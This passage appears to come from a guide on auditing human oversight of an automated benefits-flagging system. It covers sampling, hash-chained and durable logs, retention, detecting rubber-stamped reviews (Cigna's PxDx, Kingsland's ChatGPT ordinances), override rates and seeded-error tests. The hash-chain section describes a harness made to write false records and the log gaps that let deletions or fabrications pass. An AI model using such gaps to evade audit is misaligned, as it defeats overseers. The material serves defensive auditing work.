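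Suppose 1% of the cases are faulty. One randomly chosen case is sound with probability 0.99, two are both sound with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and *n* are all sound with probability 0.99ⁿ. The examiner wants this probability to be 5% or less, so that a sample with no faults would be surprising if 1% of the cases were faulty:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The smallest sample that works is 299 cases. If 1% of all cases are faulty, the chance of finding no faults is just above 5% with 298 cases and 4.95% with 299. If more than 1% are faulty, the chance is even lower. An examiner who finds no faults in 299 randomly chosen cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all cases are faulty.

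The 95% means that if the test were repeated in an office where 1% or more of the cases are faulty, it would give false reassurance at most one time in twenty. The calculation treats each draw as independent, so it slightly overstates the sample needed for an office with 12,000 cases, where about 295 would be enough.

A shortcut for estimating the highest plausible fault rate is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases, so 300 clean cases give a rate of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies this rule to drug trials that found no side effects, and adds that one must ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same goes for records, so the examiner has to define a fault before she starts. If she counts a case as sound whenever it has a review entry, 299 clean cases don't show whether the entries are accurate.

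Each fault found in the sample raises the upper limit on the fault rate substantially. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an American audit guide, gives an upper limit of 1.0% for 300 cases with no faults, 1.6% with one fault and 2.1% with two. For 500 cases with one fault, the limit is still 1.0%. An examiner who wants to allow for one fault and keep the limit at 1.0% has to choose 500 cases at the outset, because extending the sample whenever the result is poor gives the office extra chances to pass by luck.

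In the benefits office, a sample of 299 would contain about 15 cases with no review entry, so the examiner would almost certainly discover the problem, but she would not know which claimants outside the sample it affects. Even a sample with no faulty cases is compatible with as many as 119 in the quarter, each affecting someone's income. Full matching is therefore better wherever it is possible.

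Where the examiner draws the sample from matters as much as its size. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, an older guide from the US government's audit office, requires a complete list to draw from. The examiner needs to use the ledger, because a sample drawn from the review log would include only cases with a review entry and miss the 600 without one.

The guide also forbids replacing a case whose file is missing with another case, a mistake that a helpful records clerk could easily make. If staff cannot find the file, the examiner must report that as a result.

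Picking cases at a fixed interval can also miss faults. To get about 300 cases from 12,000, an examiner might take every 40th. If there are exactly 200 cases a day, she would check the same five positions in the queue every day. If a lunchtime backup interrupts logging and none of those positions falls then, she will miss the fault. Choosing cases with computer-generated random numbers avoids this problem.

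The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, bases sample size on the purpose of the test and the efficiency of the design. An examiner who wants the same assurance about each of the eight caseworkers needs nearly 300 cases from each. An examiner who mainly wants to find faults can concentrate on disputed claims instead, but the fault rate among those claims will not be representative of the rest.

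### What a hash chain exposes

Matching and sampling show what is in a log today, not whether someone has changed it since the events. Many logging tools address this with a hash chain, which relies on the fact that a hash changes when the data behind it does. The chain works like this:

1. The system combines the first log entry with a fixed starting value and computes a hash, h₁.
2. It combines the second entry with h₁ and computes h₂.
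3. It combines the third entry with h₂ and computes h₃, and so on for every later entry.

An auditor checks the log by recomputing every hash and comparing it with the stored one. Suppose the second entry says that a caseworker confirmed a flag at 14:09, and someone changes the time to 14:30. The entry's recomputed hash no longer matches the stored hash, h₂. If that person also replaces h₂, the third entry's recomputed hash no longer matches h₃, because the system computed h₃ from the old h₂.

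*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a version in which the hashes also depend on a secret key. Its five attacks were changing an entry, deleting a middle one, swapping two, replacing a hash with random characters, and forging a hash while updating the next entry to match. The check detected all five in each of 100 trials. The paper didn't test cutting entries off the end of the log, which a plain chain can't detect.

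| What happens to the log | Does the chain expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits an entry | Yes |
| Someone deletes or reorders entries in the middle | Yes |
| Someone edits an entry and recomputes all the later hashes | Only if they lack a secret key the hashes depend on, or an outsider holds a later hash |
| Someone removes the last entries | Only if an outsider holds the latest hash |
| The system never logs an event | No |
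| The system writes a false entry | No |

If the office's log has 200 entries and someone removes the last ten, the remaining 190 still form a valid chain. To make such a removal detectable, the office can send the latest hash every evening to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. Anyone who later removed or rewrote that day's entries would be unable to reproduce the hash. Entries added since the last hash was sent remain exposed, so an office can shorten that period by sending the hash every hour.

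The last two rows of the table cause the most misunderstanding. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness write false records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified every time because the records had not changed since the harness wrote them. Comparing them with the outside ledger revealed the errors in all 28 runs. Some developers acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

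Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose author is building a log-signing tool, overstates its case in claiming that a log has no value as evidence if someone could silently alter it. An editable log is decent evidence when it agrees with the payment system, the postal records and the claimant's own letter. Sealing a log also doesn't make it complete if 600 reviews were never recorded in it.

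An auditor can test the log's tamper protection on a copy. She changes one entry, deletes another from the middle, and cuts off the last ten, running the verification program after each change. If the program accepts the copy without the last ten entries, the office needs to show her a hash that someone else holds. If the log uses digital signatures, she should get the verification key from a source other than the log, because a forger could supply a matching key along with the forged entries.

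### Storing the record before the system acts

Some log entries disappear because the system acts before it has saved them. A computer usually holds new data in temporary memory before writing it to permanent storage. If the benefits system sends a letter and the server crashes a moment later, the record of the letter may be lost. A hash chain doesn't reveal the loss, because the entry was never added to the chain.

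The alternative is to wait until storage confirms that it has the record, and only then act. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured what this costs. The prototype checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt, which states whether the record had reached durable storage. These are the median results on one laptop-class processor, with four requests in progress at a time:

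| When the system replies | Time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, with no record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| After writing the record to temporary memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| After full synchronisation to storage | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the record to reach storage made each request about 113 times slower than keeping it in temporary memory. That is a serious slowdown for a service that handles thousands of requests a second, but it is trivial for the benefits office, whose 200 flags a day would take less than a second at 244 a second. A supplier that cites speed as its reason for not saving the office's records first should have to produce figures.

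The numbers come from one machine running a single simple policy and leave out network delays, so another system could be faster or slower. Beshane also lists what the receipts don't prove. A request that bypasses the check gets no receipt. Someone who controls the signing key can show different histories to different people, and an operator can replace the whole log with an older copy that is still valid but lacks the later entries. A claimant's adviser who had kept a later receipt could expose this by asking for the matching record.

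Some designs go further and block an action if any required control fails to respond. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that does this and also produces a structured record of every decision. This makes a missing record less likely, but only for actions that pass through the controlled route. If a caseworker can still type a letter in a word processor, the office also needs the ledger comparison.

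An examiner can test durability on a test copy of the system. She has someone confirm a flag, then cuts the power as soon as the letter goes to the print queue. After the restart, either both the letter and the review entry should be there, or neither should.

### An older model: electronic records in the drug industry

Regulators faced the problem of editable electronic records long before the AI Act. A US federal rule known as 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under food and drug regulation, such as the test results for a batch of medicine. The clause on audit trails, 11.10(e), has been in force since 1997. As eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* sets it out, it requires:

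- secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trails
- independent recording of the date and time when operators create, change or delete a record
- changes that do not obscure the earlier information
- keeping the trail at least as long as the record it describes
- access for the agency to review and copy the trail

Suppose a caseworker changes a claimant's income from zero to €640. Under a rule like this, the zero would have to stay visible beside the new figure, with the time of the change. The computer would also have to generate the audit trail, so the caseworker could not write her own account of the edit.

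The clause is more specific than Article 12 of the AI Act about preserving a record's earlier contents, though it doesn't require a hash chain or any other particular technology. It is also narrower, because it covers changes to records and would not by itself capture which model version scored a claim or what the caseworker could see.

Compliance with §11.10(e) is still not routine after almost thirty years. Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, describes the clause as one of the most under-implemented in its field, because many teams only log who changed what and when. An AI supplier that offers "full audit logging" may mean no more than that. A tester can check by changing a value in the test system and asking to see the old one.

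### The retention test

A complete and well-protected log is useless once the office has deleted it. *ComplianceAtlas* checks retention by comparing the period an organisation states with the AI Act's six-month minimum. This is a sensible start, but logs may not last for the stated period. For example, a full disk can cause logs to be overwritten after four months when the policy is to keep them for twelve. The examiner should ask for the oldest record of each kind that the office can still retrieve and read.

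Suppose the benefits office does this on 1 October 2026:

| Record | Oldest one the office can retrieve |
|---|---|
| Case ledger | January 2019 |
| Review entries | 1 July 2025 |
| Model log | 1 April 2026 |
| Model version and settings | 15 May 2026, the date of the last update |

The model log goes back six months and would meet the minimum. But the office can fully reconstruct a decision only if all four records survive, so its complete audit trails go back only to 15 May 2026. If claimants have twelve months to appeal, anyone whose payments stopped between 1 October 2025 and 14 May 2026 can still challenge a decision that the office can no longer fully explain. Keeping the trail as long as the case record, as 11.10(e) requires, would have prevented this.

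Keeping records only for the time allowed for complaints is not quite enough either. A claimant may appeal on the last day, and the appeal may then take four months, so the office would need sixteen months of records. It also needs a way to stop the automatic deletion of a case's records once someone disputes the case. Data protection law does not allow the office to keep everything forever.

One old entry may remain after the others from that time have been deleted, perhaps because someone copied it for an earlier complaint. The examiner should therefore match the entire oldest month against the ledger, as she did for the quarter. She should also ask whether the system deletes entries when they reach a certain age or when the log reaches a certain size. A fixed-size log that holds 180 days of entries at 200 flags a day will hold only 90 days if the model starts flagging 400 a day. The office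 would then lose half its history in the period when claimants have most reason to complain.

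## Detecting reviews that were recorded but not carried out

The benefits office's review log has 11,400 entries for the quarter. Each shows that a caseworker recorded a decision on a flag, but the entry would be the same if the caseworker had never looked at the claimant's file. An examiner therefore has to rely on indirect signs to find reviews that weren't carried out. The easiest test uses only the number of reviews and the hours staff had for them.

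### The capacity test

The eight caseworkers' 480 hours allow about 152 seconds for each of the 11,400 reviews. (The figure of 2.4 minutes, or 144 seconds, spreads the same hours over all 12,000 flags, including the 600 with no review entry.)

The office's manual expects a review to take ten minutes. At that pace, 11,400 reviews would take 1,900 hours, almost four times the 480 hours available. In that time, the caseworkers could have completed 2,880 ten-minute reviews, about a quarter of the total, but only if they spent no time on the others. If each of the others took 30 seconds, the caseworkers could have completed about 2,430 ten-minute reviews, or 21%.

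If the 480-hour figure is correct, most reviews took less than the ten minutes the manual requires, regardless of what the log entries for individual cases show. The test doesn't identify which reviews these were, and it doesn't prove that any were recorded without being carried out, since a simple flag may need less than ten minutes.

The number of hours is the easiest part to dispute. Caseworkers may have stayed late or reviewed flags in time meant for other work, which an examiner can check against rotas, payroll and login times. But somebody would surely have noticed if each caseworker had spent about four hours a day on reviews instead of one, the amount needed to explain the whole shortfall.

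### Time from opening to decision

To find how long a review took, the examiner subtracts the time when the caseworker opened the case from the time when the caseworker decided it. The examiner should look at the spread of these times as well as the average, because an average of 152 seconds could mean that every review took about that long, or that 9,000 took 20 seconds and 2,400 took almost eleven minutes.

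What counts as too short should come from a trial. If experienced caseworkers judge 30 flags properly and the quickest takes 45 seconds, then recorded reviews of under 45 seconds deserve a closer look. Some will have innocent explanations:

- The caseworker read the file in the morning and reopened it after lunch only to enter her decision. The examiner should add up all the periods for which she had the case open.
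- The answer was obvious, as when the first line on the screen reports that the claimant has died.
- Two clocks disagreed. If the opening time comes from a caseworker's computer that runs 30 seconds fast and the decision time comes from the server, a 40-second review will look like a ten-second one. Decisions that seem to come before the case was opened are a sign of this fault.

A very short viewing time is better evidence that a review was not carried out than a long one is that it was. A reviewer cannot read ten pages of bank statements in four seconds, but could leave them on the screen for ten minutes without reading them.

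### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over review times concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, signs the denial. Former employees said the directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds.

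According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. The article doesn't explain how anyone measured the 1.2 seconds. This is a weakness because claims signed in a batch have no separate opening and decision times, so the figure may be a total time divided by the number of claims.

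The capacity test gives a limit that doesn't depend on this figure. A Cigna spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in January and February 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had an average of at most 9.5 seconds per case. This limit still relies on the spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said its numbers counted total denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

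Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they happen after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

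Better timing data would settle only part of this dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what a review has to include. Comparing a code with a policy might take a doctor only a few seconds, especially if fifty claims in a row have the same mismatch, but a doctor who has to open the patient's file needs longer.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record, saw that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and found the test medically necessary. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a small number of successful appeals is weak evidence that the reviews were sound.

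Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but allowed two others to continue. One is that Cigna broke its duty to follow the terms of the insurance plans, which said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The other relies on California's rule that only a licensed clinician may deny coverage for lack of medical necessity.

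Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions. The court refused to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, under the patients' allegations, the doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a request and cannot even oversee the algorithm. The court had to take those allegations as true at this stage, so it made no finding about how long the reviews took.

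Three of the six plaintiffs can pursue neither claim. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that the three had received none. They replied that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence for this. The court accepted that the system had never processed their insurance claims.

The lawsuit is still some way from trial. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. Both sides proposed setting the trial date after the court rules on that request. They have also agreed to coordinate evidence gathering with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

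### Batches, unopened files and repeated reasons

Three other signals come from the review log and the log of document views.

| Signal | How to compute it | Innocent explanation | How to check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in batches | Sort each reviewer's decisions by time and count those made within a few seconds of each other | She judged the cases one by one and submitted the decisions together | See whether she opened each case separately beforehand |
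| Files never opened | Count decisions with no earlier view of a document that the reviewer needed | The preview pane shows the document without logging a view, or she had a paper copy | Preview a document in a test case and see whether the log records it |
| Identical reasons | Ignore capitals and punctuation, then count how often each text occurs | Many claims turn on the same fact, or the office supplied the wording | Compare the reason with the documents in a few of the cases |

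Each of these signals is fairly weak alone. If 3,000 confirmations give the reason "undeclared income", the model may be good at finding undeclared income. The signals are much stronger when they conflict within one case. If a caseworker wrote "bank statement shows regular wages" and nobody had opened the statement, she either saw it somewhere else or made the reason up. An examiner can ask her about that specific conflict, which is fairer than asking why her reasons are repetitive.

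A reason that merely repeats the model's explanation deserves the same suspicion. If the screen displays "two unexplained deposits" and the caseworker types "two unexplained deposits", her entry is evidence that she read the screen, but not that she reviewed the case.

### Kingsland's chat sessions

Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, is a harder case because the timing data come from the tool that wrote the text, not from where any review would have happened. The reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions involved in writing laws. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) recounts that Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, responded with an export of his entire ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

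In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT in one sentence for an ordinance on water backflow (water flowing the wrong way in the pipes). ChatGPT offered a fuller version, then a resolution setting fees, then a guide for staff and customers, and he said yes each time. The whole conversation took three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*, a column in the Uruguayan newspaper El País. Kingsland's council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later. In December Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules on data centres and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. A draft appeared in under a minute, and the council passed the ordinance 3–0 less than three months later.

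Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that when Hsieh showed Spell evidence that whole ordinances came from ChatGPT, Spell replied that "every single ordinance does get human review". He also said that the city uses a draft as written if it meets his needs without editing, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a person can read a draft carefully and find nothing to change.

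The session times can't disprove his account. They show how long he spent in ChatGPT, but he could have printed the draft and read it that evening, and two weeks passed before the council voted on the water rules. The city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. The AI Governance Institute treats sessions of three minutes or less whose output became law verbatim as an example of oversight failing in practice, but the timings alone don't support that conclusion.

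The mistakes in the adopted texts are better evidence, because any review that took place failed to catch them. Gaddy didn't recognise a $50 inspection fee in the water rules, and said that a $25 annual charge for each device was an error because people were supposed to pay it once. The data centre ordinance mentioned a "Heavy Industrial" district that Kingsland's code reportedly doesn't have. The council rescinded that ordinance two months after passing it, when it emerged that there had been no public hearing.

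The transcripts can also help show where a rule came from. Spell couldn't remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the minimum distance between small homes and existing housing estates, but an examiner could search the transcripts for the first mention of the figure. But the transcripts can't supply reasons if nobody had any. When Hsieh asked Spell to explain a decision in a resolution that suspended apartment building, Spell said Hsieh would have to ask GPT.

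If the times don't establish whether a review took place, an examiner can compare the draft with the final text. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes a letter that the mayor of Bellingham, Washington, sent in support of a grant application. About half of its sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output, so somebody had worked on the rest. In Kingsland, the council adopted a policy on discrimination in which only the contact details differed from ChatGPT's draft. The comparison shows how little anyone changed but, as with a confirmed flag, it doesn't show whether anyone had thought about the draft.

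### The override rate

The benefits office's caseworkers overrode 114 of the 11,400 flags they reviewed, an override rate of 1%. This looks suspiciously low, but the number means nothing until one knows how often the model is wrong. The relation is:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong flags that reviewers reject, and *f* is the share of correct flags that they reject by mistake. Quite different situations can produce the same override rate:

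| Flags that are wrong (*e*) | Wrong flags rejected (*c*) | Correct flags rejected (*f*) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 8% | 12.5% | 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 0% | about 1% | 1% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 8% | 100% | about 24% | 30% |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the first row from the third. In the first, the model is rarely wrong and the reviewers catch every mistake, while in the third they catch none and reject only correct flags.

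A high rejection rate can also indicate a problem. If reviewers reject 30% of flags, they may be right to do so, in which case the model is wrong too often and, on the EDPS's advice, should not be in production. Or the model may be reasonably good and the reviewers may be rejecting many correct flags, perhaps because they distrust it or because rejecting a flag takes one click while confirming it requires a written reason.

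### Deciding a random sample again

To find out how often the model is wrong, the examiner draws 400 recorded reviews at random and asks experienced caseworkers who had no part in them to decide the cases again. They shouldn't see the model's score or the first caseworker's decision, since either could sway them. She can also mix in some claims that the model did not flag, so that the caseworkers don't assume something is wrong with every file.

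Suppose they conclude that 32 of the 400 flags, or 8%, were wrong. At that rate, the full set of 11,400 reviews included about 912 wrong flags. Even if all 114 overrides were correct, the reviewers caught only 12.5% of the wrong flags and confirmed the other 798 or so. If some overrides were mistaken, the reviewers caught fewer. Deciding all 114 overrides again would show how many were correct and would take 19 hours at ten minutes each.

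With a sample of 400, the true share of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 11%. The reviewers caught at most 20% of the wrong flags if the share is 5%, and at most 9% if it is 11%. The office has a serious problem in either case.

The second decision may be wrong, so another experienced caseworker should independently decide part of the sample. If the two caseworkers often disagree, whether a decision is wrong is partly a matter of opinion, and the 8% figure is less reliable.

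The examiner must also decide which documents people can use when they review a case again. In case 20417, someone working from Novak's review screen would probably have confirmed the flag too, while someone with the claimant's letter would have rejected it. The examiner should therefore note, for each wrong flag, whether the reviewer could have seen the mistake. If most of the 32 errors were visible on the screen, the reviews were probably careless or never carried out. If most could be found only in documents elsewhere, the caseworkers may have judged the cases properly on poor information, and telling them to be more diligent would not help.

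### Differences between reviewers

If the office assigns flags at random, each of the eight caseworkers should receive a similar mix, and large differences in their decisions need an explanation. Each reviewed about 1,425 flags. At an override rate of 1%, each would override about 14 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,425 × 0.01 × 0.99), or just under four. A caseworker could easily have nine or nineteen overrides by chance, but zero would be very unlikely.

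Finding out which reviewer has the problem takes more work. Suppose one caseworker made 58 of the 114 overrides and the other seven made eight each. A manager looking for outliers would question her first, but the problem may lie with her colleagues. If 8% of flags are wrong, each caseworker received about 114 wrong ones. She may have caught half of hers while her colleagues caught at most 7% of theirs, or she may have rejected dozens of correct flags. Reviewing her 58 overrides again would show which explanation is right.

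The usual innocent explanation for different confirmation rates is that the reviewers had different kinds of cases. An experienced caseworker may get the self-employed claimants, whose irregular income causes the model to make more errors. To check this, the examiner can compare reviewers within one type of claim, or give the same 50 flags to two caseworkers without telling them. Similar rates don't prove that the reviews were carried out, because eight people who confirm every flag will also have the same rate.

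### When reviewers adapt to the measures

Caseworkers will change their behaviour once they know what the office measures. If the office queries every review under 45 seconds, they can leave files open while they do something else. They can also click through documents without reading them, reword a stock reason, and reject a few flags a week so that their override rate doesn't look too low. Even honest caseworkers may do this if they have 24 flags to clear in an hour, because they have to save time somehow.

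Some proposed controls make it easy to record a review that wasn't carried out. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off entry before anyone approves an AI-drafted document. A reviewer could meet this requirement by moving a comma. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which may have encouraged haste.

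Checking several signals together makes a review harder to fake because the signals constrain each other. If a caseworker kept each of her 24 daily files open for ten minutes, the log would show four hours of reviewing in a one-hour slot, so many of the files must have been open at the same time. The examiner can count each minute only once, which brings the average back down to about 152 seconds per file. But a caseworker who opened one file at a time, waited two and a half minutes and read nothing would still pass.

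The caseworker would have much more trouble getting past a second decision on a random sample of her cases. She can't tell which cases the examiner will draw, and she can't reliably reject the wrong flags without working out which ones they are. The examiner must measure the share of wrong flags she caught, not how often her decisions match the second ones, because a caseworker who confirmed everything would match on 92% of cases.

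Sampling can't replace the other signals, though. If a caseworker confirmed a correct flag without reading the file, deciding the case again won't show that she skipped the review. Under the UK's test, her decision may still count as solely automated. Only the recorded times, document views and reasons can show that she didn't review the case.

The sample is also too small to judge individual caseworkers. It includes about 50 cases from each, of which perhaps four are wrong flags, so a caseworker who misses three could just be unlucky. The office could combine samples from several quarters, or seed errors to give each reviewer more wrong flags.

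Managers can also manipulate the exercise by choosing lenient colleagues to decide the cases again or by letting them see the original decisions. It is safer for someone outside the team to draw the sample and keep the results. Deciding 400 cases again at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. If the office took those hours from the eight caseworkers' 480, the average review time would drop from 152 seconds to about 130, so the office needs to find the time elsewhere.

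## Testing whether reviewers can catch errors

A caseworker can open every document, spend ten minutes on a claim, write down a specific reason and still confirm a wrong flag. She may not know that loan repayments don't count as income, or she may miss the relevant line in the bank statement. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong. Overseers are more likely to miss these cues if they are inattentive, unmotivated or poorly trained.

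An examiner can't detect this kind of failure from the oversight record. She can see what the caseworker opened, how long the review took and why the caseworker agreed with the model, but she can't tell a correct confirmation from a mistaken one unless she knows the right answer. Other caseworkers can provide right answers by deciding the cases again, but this is a slow way to collect errors. If 8% of flags are wrong, they would have to decide about 1,250 cases to find 100 wrong flags, which would take about 208 hours. In a seeded-error test, the examiner instead puts 100 flags she knows are wrong into the queue and counts how many the reviewers reject.

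### Test images in airport baggage

Many airports already test their baggage screeners this way. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, she checks the scan again with the fake removed, so the fake can't hide a real weapon.

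It was long unclear whether screeners who spot the fake threats also spot real weapons. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is encouraging because screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

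Test images also help because people are known to miss more targets in a search when targets are rare. In the benefits office, a caseworker who reviews 25 flags a day currently sees about two wrong ones. If a better model got only 0.5% of flags wrong, she would see a wrong one every eight working days and might stop expecting any.

A fair test needs both fake threats and harmless images, so that the airport can measure false alarms as well as detections. Airport (2002), a trade magazine, pointed out that someone who rejects every image in a test detects 100% of the threats.

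The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, requires local managers to check scores every month and retrain screeners who fall below a target. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), the TSA may replace test images that nearly everyone detects, and it reassesses those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. But nearly 14% of airports sent the TSA no results in 2013. The TSA said some data were missing because the test software didn't work with some new X-ray machines, so the test images had been off for a long time. An office that runs seeded tests should check after each software update that the test cases still reach its reviewers.

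### How to run the test

For the benefits office, the examiner could proceed as follows:

1. She chooses errors that the model really makes. The 32 wrong flags found in the random sample are a good source, once she has changed the names, dates and amounts. The caseworker must be able to find the error in documents on the review screen, so case 20417 would not be a fair test.
2. She asks two experienced caseworkers from outside the team to decide each test case without knowing the intended answer, and drops any case on which they disagree with it or with each other.
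3. She adds control cases, which are flags she knows to be correct, and prepares them in the same way. If only the wrong flags had invented names, reviewers could learn to recognise the names instead of the errors.
4. She tells the caseworkers that tests take place but not when, or which cases are tests. Someone outside the team keeps the list, and the cases arrive a few at a time.
5. She makes sure that no test case affects a real person. Each has an invented claimant number that the payment and letter systems reject, and she tries out this block before the test starts. The phone number on the file should reach the examiner, because a diligent caseworker may ring the claimant.
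6. She decides in advance what counts as catching an error. A sensible rule is that the caseworker must reject the flag, or refer it to someone senior, and give a reason that fits the error. A rejection for an irrelevant reason may just be luck, so she counts it separately.

If she plants a wrong flag on a real claim instead of inventing a claim, a caseworker must review that claim afterwards, just as the airport screener looks at the bag again. She should also exclude the test cases from the office's ordinary statistics, because they would distort the override rate.

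Airports give feedback immediately because they also use the images for training. The office should wait until the test is over, because caseworkers who learned which cases were fake would improve during the test and might warn their colleagues. Managers should not run the test themselves. The TSA concluded in 2015 that earlier results from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable and probably too favourable, and hired a contractor to run independent tests.

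### The benefits office's result

Suppose the office runs the test in the following quarter, with 100 seeded errors and 100 control cases. The test adds three or four cases a day to the usual 200 and takes about eight of the quarter's 480 review hours at the caseworkers' normal pace.

| Test cases | Flag rejected | Flag confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seeded errors | 12 | 88 |
| 100 correct control cases | 0 | 100 |

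The caseworkers caught 12% of the errors, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%. They wrongly overturned none of the control cases.

This fits the 1% override rate from the earlier quarter. If 8% of flags are wrong and reviewers reject 12% of those and none of the correct ones, the expected override rate is:

0.08 × 0.12 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.0096, or about 1%

For 11,400 reviews, that means about 109 overrides, and the log has 114. The comparison also checks the test itself. If the caseworkers had caught 60 of the 100 seeded errors, the expected override rate would have been at least 4.8%, well above the 1% in the log. The examiner would then have to suspect that her errors were easier than real ones or that the caseworkers had recognised them.

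The real overrides also put an upper bound on how often caseworkers reject correct flags. Caseworkers made no mistakes in 100 control cases, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. About 10,488 of the 11,400 flags were correct, so wrongly rejecting 3% of them would have produced about 315 overrides. Caseworkers made only 114 overrides, so the rate can't have been much above 1%.

The result describes the team and says very little about any one caseworker, each of whom saw only 12 or 13 seeded errors. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of screeners' scores, meaning the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences in skill and not from chance. They found that about 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. They also confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length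 of a test:

r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the known reliability, and k is the length of the new test divided by that of the old one. For 12.5 errors instead of 100, k is 0.125, and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.23. If caseworkers differ in skill about as much as screeners do, more than three quarters of the variation between their scores would be due to chance. At this pace, the office would need two years to test each caseworker on 100 errors, and the resulting reliability of 0.7 would be enough only for a first indication. Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. By the same formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 errors.

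### Inability and reluctance

A reviewer might confirm a wrong flag because she can't tell that it is wrong, or because she doubts it but is reluctant to overrule the model. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating these causes with signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception. They call a person's ability to detect errors *sensitivity*, and the tendency to report an error given the evidence the person perceives *response bias*.

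The theory assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong flags arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two overlap. She rejects a flag when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold, where zero is neutral and a high value means that she needs strong evidence before she rejects anything. Both can be calculated from the test:

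d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of seeded errors that reviewers reject, F is the share of control cases they reject, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Because z is not finite for a share of zero, a common correction adds half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. H is then 12.5/101 and F is 0.5/101, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a *c* of about 1.9.

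| Errors rejected | Control cases rejected | d′ | *c* | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
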